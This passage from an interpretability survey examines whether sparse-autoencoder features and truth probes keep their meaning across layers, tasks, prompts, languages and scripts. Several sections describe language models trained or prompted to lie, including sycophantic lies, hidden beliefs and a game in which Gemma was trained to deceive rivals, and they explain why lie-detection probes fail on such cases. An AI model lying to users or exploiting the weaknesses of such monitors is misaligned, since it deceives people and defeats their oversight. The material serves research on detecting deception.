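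Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers, high output scores were typical of the last third, and few latents had both. Discarding latents with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of the sample and clearly improved steering, while discarding the same number at random did not.

Arad and colleagues also tested the filter on AxBench, where Wu and colleagues had found SAEs poor at steering. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, latents with output scores of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 on the benchmark, nearly three times the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues reported. The filter accounts for only part of this gain, because the unfiltered latents scored 0.293 when Arad and colleagues repeated the test. In their own runs, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

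Jørgensen and Hansen could usually steer with latents chosen for the topics they responded to, so latents that detect a concept can sometimes steer too. Topics may differ from words like "primary" in this respect because a topic tends to continue from one sentence to the next, while such a word is rarely followed by itself. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, as Arad and colleagues did, that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones to steer with. It also found that latents close to the direction of a probe often work about as well.

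### Do well-labelled SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared labelling scores with steering scores across 90 SAEs. The SAEs covered three language models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 3B), five SAE types and six levels of sparsity, each with about 16,000 latents. For each SAE, a language model wrote and tested labels for 1,000 latents. The researchers then steered with 100 of these latents on ten instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and the other five to compute the final score. A model judge rated each output from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

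To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

The rank correlation between the SAEs' label quality and steering performance was τ = 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with better labels therefore also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with τ = 0.54 at about 50 active latents per token. It was slightly negative at about 520 and 820 active latents, though the intervals included zero. It also varied by SAE type, from 0.42 for JumpReLU to −0.20 for gated SAEs, though the interval for gated SAEs included zero.

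Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting latents this way improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over selecting them by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the selected latents, the correlation between labelling and steering was about zero.

The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it cannot show whether the better-labelled latents within one SAE steer better. A poor steering score is also only weak evidence against a label, because the score also falls when the model ignores the instruction or writes badly. But the study suggests that labelling scores do not predict which SAEs will be useful for steering.

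### Concepts and functions

Some features may have a consistent role without consistently affecting particular words. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish value-like features from pointer-like ones, terms borrowed from programming. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same words. A copying feature should promote "enlarged" in a prompt where that is the word to copy, and "dispute" in a prompt where that is the word to copy.

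They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed:

Δ = (scores without the latent) − (scores with the latent).

Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. If the comparison run had used the original activation, Δ would also have included the SAE's reconstruction error. The experiments covered three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

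Few latents pushed the output in a single direction, whether they were associated with countries or with copying and rule-following. The effects of the country latents more often fitted a pattern with a few dimensions, while those of the others were mostly scattered. The groups are not fully comparable, because Hoang and colleagues chose the country latents through interventions and looked for the others among latents active just before the answer. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a correctly named feature must steer the output the same way everywhere. A label such as "copy the word that came next" needs a test in which the expected output changes with the prompt.

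### A complete case from neutrino physics

In physics, instruments and simulations, rather than people or other models, can supply the labels for checking a feature. IceCube is a neutrino detector made of light sensors frozen into the Antarctic ice. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a model that estimates the direction a neutrino came from using the light pulses from one event. It condenses each event into 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head calculates the direction from these alone. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the 256 numbers without labels, and it explained over 99% of their variance.

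The data were a million simulated events. IceCube flags pulses that it did not fully digitise, which are more likely to be noise. The researchers called an event "clean" if flagged pulses made up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its measured charge, which reflects the amount of light. They called it "auxiliary-dominated" if flagged pulses made up more than 90% of its pulses and more than 80% of its charge. They used separate sets of events to train the SAE, find candidate latents, check them and intervene on them, and set the thresholds for passing before each check.

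The association test ranked latents by how well their strength identified each kind of event. Of the 13 leading candidates, seven were for clean events and six for auxiliary-dominated ones. Only latent 640, for clean events, and latent 195, for auxiliary-dominated ones, reached the required AUROC of 0.75. Both did about as well on new events.

The strongest examples alone would have been misleading. Among the 1% of events that activated latent 946 most strongly, clean events were about 15 times as common as in the whole sample, and the ratio for latent 640 was almost the same. An explainer given only each latent's top 1% of events could have labelled both latents "clean". Over all events, however, latent 946 had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.91 for latent 640.

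**Selectivity.** Clean events also tend to be brighter, so a latent could pass the first test by tracking brightness. The researchers therefore compared events of the two kinds that were alike in number of pulses, total charge, number of unflagged pulses and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. Latents 640 and 195 both passed, though latent 195 had no usable pairs once the number of unflagged pulses had to match. Latent 1006 had missed the pass mark in the first test, but its effect persisted under matching, so they kept it as a secondary feature. Of the 13 candidates, they validated three, rejected nine and set latent 973 aside for separate study.

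At this stage, the researchers also renamed latent 640 from "clean" to "bright-clean" because, among clean events alone, it separated bright ones from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82.

**Causal relevance.** To count as causal for the direction head, removing a latent had to increase the error in the estimated direction by at least 0.05°. The increase also had to stand clearly above those from 20 control removals of latents with similar firing rates, and be specific to events of the relevant kind. None of the three validated features passed:

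| Latent | Name | AUROC on new events | AUROC after matching | Change in error when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Bright-clean | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.03° |
| 1006 | Clean (secondary) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.02° |
| 195 | Auxiliary activity | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.00° |
| 973 | None validated | 0.56 | Failed | 13.5° |

By comparison, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the estimated direction by 56°. Copying the strengths of latents 640 and 1006 from clean events into auxiliary-dominated ones made no difference either. Removing 194 latents that all weakened as the flagged share rose also made no difference, so related latents were probably not compensating for the loss.

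Latent 973 had a large effect but no valid name. Its average strength rose with total charge, which suggests the label "brightness", but its strength barely distinguished bright events from dim ones. Its dose-response curve was V-shaped, with the lowest error at the latent's natural strength and higher error when the researchers raised or lowered it. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if the direction head used the latent as a measure of brightness. The latent seems instead to keep the activation in a form the head can use.

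Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second network, the uncertainty head, to predict the size of PolarBERT's error from the same 256 numbers. Removing latent 640 now raised the predicted error by roughly a third, far more than the controls did, and equivalent latents had the same kind of effect in all four SAEs trained from different seeds. Removing latent 195 lowered the predicted error, as expected, but the effect reached the pass mark in only one of the three SAEs that had such a latent. Latent 640 was the same in both tests, so a feature that is "represented but not used" in one task can be used in another.

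Bright, clean events are, as expected, easier to reconstruct, and the researchers treat the uncertainty head partly as a check that their method can detect a causal feature. The evidence for the auxiliary feature is also weaker than it appears in the table, because the feature passed every available control in only one of the four SAEs, while an equivalent of latent 640 did so in three.

### Does a valid feature need a causal role?

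Lee and colleagues argue that interpretations must make predictions that interventions could prove wrong. If researchers want to repair a model by changing its "gender bias" feature, the feature has to be a stable part of the mechanism with predictable effects. They find that many proposed features do not meet this requirement. Changing one often affects several behaviours, the effect varies between similar inputs, and several different features can appear to control the same behaviour. On this view, a name that has not passed a causal test only describes when the feature is active.

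The opposing view is that a feature can detect a concept without affecting the model's output, just as a thermometer measures a room's temperature without heating it. Even Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity places no requirement on what the score affects. A detector should therefore be tested by changing the input, and latent 640 did well on that test. Its strength fell when the researchers added artificial flagged pulses to events or removed pulses at random, as expected from its name. On this view, its failure to influence the direction head is no reason to rename it.

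Much of this disagreement depends on whether a label is given the text reading or the model reading. Only the model reading requires the feature to affect the output on at least one task, because it implies that the model uses the information.

Causal tests can also be useful in practice for features that serve only as monitors, because further training may not preserve information that the model does not need for its task. In PolarBERT, a probe for total charge explained 99.7% of the variance before the model was trained to estimate directions and 96.0% afterwards. That loss is small, and a monitor can remain usable if researchers recheck it after each round of training. Joshi and colleagues likewise hold that different uses require different guarantees. Classification requires only that the two classes stay separable in the activations, while editing one fact requires a feature that can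 change without altering others.

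## Whether a probe tracks the same concept in new contexts

A probe can be a useful detector even if the model never uses the information the probe reads, but only if the probe still detects the same concept in texts unlike its training examples. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with truth probes, which they train on true and false statements, hoping the probes will also detect when a model outputs a statement it represents as false. These probes often separate true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. On other kinds of statement, some do no better than guessing, and some rank false statements above true ones.

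### Two concepts with the same labels

Suppose every true statement in a training set is also the answer the user expects. A probe could learn to detect either truth or expected answers. The labels are the same for both, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy on that set which one the probe learned. They need cases where the two differ, which they can create by asking the model to play a liar, so that the user expects false statements.

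In an invented example, each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 for an expected statement and −2 for an unexpected one.

| Request | Statement | True? | Expected? | Activation | Score, probe trained on facts only | Score, probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a fact | Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
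| State a fact | Paris is in Spain | No | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Play a liar | Paris is in France | Yes | No | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Play a liar | Paris is in Spain | No | Yes | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the top two rows is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It depends more on expectation than on truth because expectation changes the activations more. When the model plays a liar, this probe ranks the false statement above the true one, even though the first number in each activation still distinguishes them. Training on all four rows, again with truth as the label, gives (2, 0), which is correct in every case.

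Researchers usually report such results as an AUROC, here the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A probe whose scores are unrelated to truth gets about 0.5. The facts-only probe gets 1 on the top two rows and 0 on the bottom two, and reversing its sign would turn the 0 into a 1. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore suggests that the probe's output is related to truth, but in the opposite direction from the one intended. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the test is large. With 600 true and 600 false statements and no real relation, the AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.017, so 0.28 would be about 13 standard deviations below 0.5. Correcting such a probe by reversing its sign requires knowing in which contexts it is reversed.

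### Negation and belief

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained truth probes on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this on LLaMA 30B with good results, including 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. They then tried negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on the other subjects, almost entirely in affirmative sentences, classified only 37–41% of the negated facts correctly. Adding the affirmative versions of the facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

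They compare this with an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Truth is a harder case, they argue, because researchers can train a probe only on statements whose labels are beyond dispute. Among such statements, the true ones are almost exactly those that are commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Disputed statements could help separate truth from these properties, but researchers would not know how to label them. Disputed questions are also where a truth probe would be most useful.

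Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation two probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met these conditions, yet their accuracy on truth was only 50–57%. In the last layer, the probe had mostly learned to recognise negation, with an average output of 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. More varied sentences would not fully solve the problem, because for any statement x and any property P,

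Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as consistent as a probe for truth.

Even an accurate truth probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The forecaster can make excellent predictions by reversing the tips, but those predictions are not the uncle's beliefs. Training likewise rewards a probe for turning activations into correct answers, whatever role the information plays in the model. To call the result a belief, researchers also need evidence that the model uses it as one. Language models might still have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true could help them predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann regard this as a largely empirical question.

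*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) turns these objections into four criteria, which a representation can meet to different degrees. The representation should be accurate on statements the model ought to know, coherent across negations and rephrasings, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Uniformity comes closest to measurement invariance, because it requires one decoding rule for every subject. If the same direction meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, a separate probe for each subject could classify every statement correctly, but the representation would not be uniform.

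Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria and got more encouraging results. Large models did well on accuracy and use, and coherence was moderate. Training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains.

### Layers, harder questions and prompts

Whether a probe fails on negation depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on sentences of this form, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences. The same training data produced probes that handled both forms only in the middle layers.

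Bürger and colleagues earlier described two directions that help explain this: a general one that separates true from false in all sentences, and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general one about 10%. The shares were roughly equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. A researcher would have concluded that the model had no general truth direction after testing only layer 7, and would have missed the problem after testing only the middle layers.

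A good result on negation does not guarantee transfer to harder questions. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Some information about truth was therefore available, but the first probe did not detect it. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the low score.

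A probe's direction can also depend on the prompt. When the question "Is the following correct?" was added before simple factual statements, a probe trained on the new prompts had a direction almost perpendicular to that of the probe trained without the question. At some layers, the original probe did much worse on the new prompts. Small changes to an input can also alter which concepts SAE latents appear to detect.

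### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of contexts on Llama 3.3 70B. Its main dataset has true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For example, the statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor counts as a fictional truth. The researchers also built two datasets of lies.

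For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to find its own answers. They then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured one of the options. They counted it as a lie when the expert favoured a different answer and the model switched to it. In the matching honest case, the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

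For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset, and probes for each of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The low score on the sycophantic cases may not be entirely due to the probes, because the model may not have been lying when it changed its answer. Smith and colleagues raised this problem with designs of this kind.

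The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Its training labels may explain this, because they mark false statements as "honest". A probe that learned literal truth from these labels would treat false statements as honest and score near 0 on ordinary statements. A probe that learned whether a statement meets the user's expectations would score near 1, because someone who asks for a fact expects a true answer. A score of 0.28 fits a mixture of the two in which literal truth has more influence.

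Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single one, which they take as evidence that general truth directions exist and that probes trained on narrow data miss them. But "truth" is a doubtful name for what this probe measures, because it has to score true statements higher in ordinary contexts and false ones higher when the model plays a dishonest person. "What the user expects" would fit both of these contexts, but not the sycophancy data, where the model gives the expert's preferred answer in both the honest and the dishonest cases.

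To predict which probes would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions with a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how activations vary in the test data,

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those activations. It explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is not very surprising, because a test dataset's own probe is almost perfect, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as getting the labels right. Ordinary cosines predict transfer less well because two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary.

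Factual truth and sycophantic lying were less separate in base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. For Qwen models, the difference appeared only when Ying and colleagues restricted the probes' weights more strongly. They suggest that the greater separation in chat models could help explain why those models are more sycophantic, but the comparison does not show that one causes the other.

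### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a simpler case in which the two concepts in a probe's training data can be separated completely. In a game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter that stands for 0 or 1, and the letter code changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising a particular letter.

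On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing". A probe trained only on ally trials is the same probe whether the researcher names it "truth" or "prescribed answer". On rival trials the labels are opposites, so for this probe

AUROC for prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

The equation follows from the labels alone and holds for any model.

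Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to rivals on every trial tested. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, over three training runs. The activations still contained the information, because a probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on them. The first probe failed because its training data fit more than one concept. Its score alone could be misread as evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

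The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the information survived, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. But the models tested on this version lied on only some of the rival trials, so it does not reproduce the main result.

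A probe can still track the right concept despite aliasing. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on these models' ally trials still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the failures other researchers have reported.

Training a new probe for each context can mislead in another way, because a difference in scores may come from the probes and not from the model. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. New probes trained on the ally trials for each version had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, which could suggest that the wording sometimes reversed the model's representation of truth. But one probe, trained on a single version and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one version, the new probe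 scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

### Correct answers and answers the model accepts

Outside artificial games, the most obvious rival to "correct" is "the model thinks this is correct", since the two usually agree. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated them by having four models answer questions about mathematics and films several times. Lu chose one correct and one wrong answer to each question, recorded the activations at the end of each answer, and then asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. This gives four groups:

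| | Model accepts answer | Model rejects answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

A correctness probe should score correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it accepted, while a probe for the model's own judgement should do the opposite. Lu trained difference-in-means directions on correctness labels in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the directions tended to score the accepted wrong answers higher. The AUROC for this ranking ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

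Lu then tried to separate the two concepts during training, using the mean activation μ of each group:

judgement direction = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness direction = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

In the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement in every combination, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction had AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441 for correctness. Balancing the labels was enough in the invented Paris example, where truth and expectation affected different numbers. If the two directions overlap in a real model, scores along the correctness direction can still follow the model's judgement. A classifier trained on all four groups might cancel the overlap, but a difference in means cannot.

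When a model rejects a correct answer, it may also have no information that the answer is correct. In Jayabahu's game, the model always had access to the bit, but a model that misremembers the cast of a film may just be wrong. In that case, a lie detector should follow what the model believes, so a direction that tracks the model's judgement could be useful under a more accurate name. Lu notes that even "judgement" may be too specific, because the direction could reflect commitment to an answer as well as an assessment of it. The study covers only confident judgements, on questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, in models with at most 14 billion parameters.

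### Three explanations for failed transfer

A truth probe may fail in a new context because the model has no single concept of truth and represents, say, factual accuracy and sycophancy separately. The model may instead have one concept that it encodes differently across contexts. Or it may have a general truth direction that the probe did not isolate because its training data was too narrow.

Training one probe on every context cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose truth affects only the first number of an activation in one context and only the second number in another. The probe (1, 0) is perfect in the first context and scores 0.5 in the second, while (1, 1) is perfect in both, even though the contexts share no truth direction. Ying and colleagues trained their combined probe on examples from every dataset they tested it on, so it could have succeeded this way.

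In a better experiment, researchers would train a probe on several contexts where truth and the other properties it is likely to track would give different labels, then test it, without retraining, in a context not used for training. They would also train a new probe in that context to check whether information about truth is present there at all.

| Unchanged probe | New probe | Most likely explanation |
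|---|---|---|
| High | High | A general direction that narrower training had missed |
| Near 0.5 | High | Separate concepts, or one concept encoded along a different direction |
| Far below 0.5 | High | Reversed encoding, or a rival concept that the training data still did not separate |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No information that a linear probe can read |

Researchers could test whether a model has two separate concepts or one concept that it encodes differently in each context. They could put the same statements in both contexts, score them with the probe trained for each context, and compare the two probes' scores on the true statements only. If the model has one concept, statements it is unsure about should get middling scores in both contexts.

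Existing results support different explanations. Probes transferred among the five types of truth without having seen examples of the types they were tested on, which supports a general direction for plain statements. Liu and colleagues also found in 2024 that training on more than 40 datasets greatly improved transfer to new tasks. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained on both ally and rival trials transferred well to new wordings of the same kind of puzzle, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 in later layers. But when Jayabahu applied probes from the version where the prompt states the bit to the version where the model infers it, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 for one model, while new probes for that version reached 1.000. Separating truth from one rival concept had not produced a direction that worked in both versions.

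Ying and colleagues argue that there are both general and specific truth directions. They first found directions that worked across all their datasets and projected them out of the activations, then did the same with directions shared by smaller groups of datasets. The remaining activations still contained directions that separated true from false in one dataset but were close to chance in the others. This is good evidence against a single direction carrying all the information about truth. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it. A probe that works across all the datasets may therefore combine several representations that the model uses separately.

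Auditors need lie-detection probes to work on kinds of deception they have not seen. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A language model that read the models' written reasoning still achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. To find out whether the activation probes failed because the activations lacked the information or because the probes had learned the wrong concept, researchers would need to train new probes on labelled lies from the same models, which an auditor does not have if the model has never been caught lying.

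## Whether features track the same concept across languages and scripts

A probe that works on many kinds of English text may still fail in Russian. Translation is a demanding test of measurement invariance because it changes nearly every token while keeping the meaning almost the same. The meaning never matches perfectly, because translators lose nuances and languages divide up some concepts differently. Changing only the alphabet avoids this problem, and Serbian is one of the few languages with two alphabets in everyday use.

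### The same sentence in two alphabets

Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one to the other without loss. The words in the two versions share no tokens, so they are unrelated as inputs to a language model. Karne compared the two versions using 30 sentences in *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), then ran a larger experiment with 300 sentences in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026). The 300 sentences came from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, educational and travel texts.

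Each of the 300 sentences appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. For each version, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which made 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases and native speakers checked them, accepting 96% of the English ones unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and correcting the rest.

Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE latents were active on the final token, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents at every layer. The Jaccard index measures how far two texts activate the same latents:

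J(s, s′) = |F(s) ∩ F(s′)| / |F(s) ∪ F(s′)|,

where F(s) is the set of latents active on text s. The index divides the number of latents active on both texts by the number active on at least one. If two texts activate 22 latents each and have 12 in common, J is 12/32, or about 0.38. These were the averages over all layers:

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
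| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Changing the alphabet made less difference than rewording the sentence. When only the meaning stayed the same, the overlap was still three times the baseline and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The pattern also held for a dictionary 16 times larger and for Llama 3.1 8B, though with lower figures. In Karne's smaller experiment, the overlap between the two Serbian versions rose from 0.50 in a model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in one with 27 billion. The overlap between unrelated sentences in the two alphabets fell from 0.42 to 0.21, so the larger model separated meaning from script much better.

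These results favour the features, but they test only something close to configural invariance, which requires the same features to respond in every condition. The index does not measure how strongly each latent fires or show what the shared latents track. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the latents most consistently active across six languages just before a model gives its answer. These latents responded to punctuation, to words such as "is" that introduce an answer, and to markers of format. Karne's baseline accounts for such latents, because unrelated sentences would share many of them too, but it does not account for latents that track only a broad topic. For example, a latent for sports news would raise the overlap between two versions of a sentence about a skier without tracking anything more specific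 in it.

### Labels that fail in Serbian

Karne next tested whether the automatic labels on Neuronpedia held up for individual latents at four layers. The test used every case in which a latent was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A language model discarded latents whose labels described a language or a surface pattern instead of content. For each other version c of the sentences, the miss rate is

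MR(c) = (selected cases in which the latent is silent on version c) / (all selected cases).

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, where the test covered 1,392 cases from 555 latents, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for English paraphrases. Some of this gap arises because Karne selected cases in which the latent had fired in both English and Russian. Suppose a latent fires on 80% of the relevant sentences in every language, independently of whether it fires in the others, but when it fires on one English wording of a sentence, it fires on another 95% of the time. In the selected cases, it would miss 5% of the English paraphrases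 and 20% of the Serbian sentences, even though it works equally well in both languages. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds.

The comparison between the two alphabets is cleaner because neither Serbian version was used in the selection and both contain the same words in the same order. At layer 16 the miss rates were almost equal, but at layer 53 misses were 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). With labels from a second language model, the ratio was 1.36. At the deepest layers tested in smaller Gemma 3 models, it was 1.33 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.18 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

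Karne also measured how often the selected latents fired on unrelated sentences, so we can tell which level of invariance fails. At layer 53, they fired on about 5% of unrelated sentences in Serbian Latin and 4% in Cyrillic, compared with 74% and 65% of the sentences for which Karne had selected them. If c is 1 for a selected sentence and 0 for an unrelated one, the linear model has nearly equal intercepts for the two alphabets, but its loadings are about 0.70 for Latin and 0.62 for Cyrillic. As a group, the latents therefore fail metric invariance between the alphabets. The averages do not show whether most latents get slightly worse in Cyrillic or a few stop working altogether, and Karne did not compare how strongly the latents fired.

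A miss does not always mean that a latent failed to detect the concept in its label. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That arguably fits the label, which does not explain why the latent fired on the other versions. The 34.6% figure is therefore not the rate at which latents missed the concepts they were named for. The difference between alphabets is still a failure of invariance, because a sentence contains the same concepts in both alphabets, and an invariant feature should respond equally to both whether or not its concept is present.

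Karne suggests that the latents work worst on the kinds of text the model saw least in training. English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and an estimated 70% of Serbian text online is in Latin letters. Miss rates rise as the text gets rarer, but a pattern across four kinds of text is weak evidence for a cause. The Cyrillic versions also take about 15% more tokens. Differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between the alphabets, but this check did not cover the miss rates.

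The experiment read activations only at the final token, so a latent that fired on "mice" mid-sentence but not at the final token would count as a miss. As Karne points out, a more general latent might fire in place of the missing one, so the model could still represent the information. The sample is also small, and Serbian is closely related to Russian, so the results may not hold for more distant languages.

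### Latents for one language or one script

A latent named "Korean" should fire only in Korean, because the language is the concept itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for such latents in Llama 3.2 1B. They used entropy, as Heap and colleagues did for tokens, but calculated it from each latent's firing rates in 15 languages. It ranges from 0 for a latent that fires in only one language to 2.7 (with natural logarithms) for one that fires equally often in all 15. Andrylie and colleagues also required a latent to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. Its firing rate in one language had to be more than twice its rate in any other.

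Of about two million latents, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing all the latents for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had relatively little effect on other languages, although English was an exception. Counting which latents were active identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool.

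This is good evidence for the names of groups of latents, but the names of single latents are less secure. One "Japanese" latent was also strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. The automatic labels for two Korean latents referred to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. If these latents met the firing-rate requirement, they were active on more than a tenth of Korean tokens. That is far more than could concern King Sejong, so the labels probably describe only the text that activated the latents most strongly.

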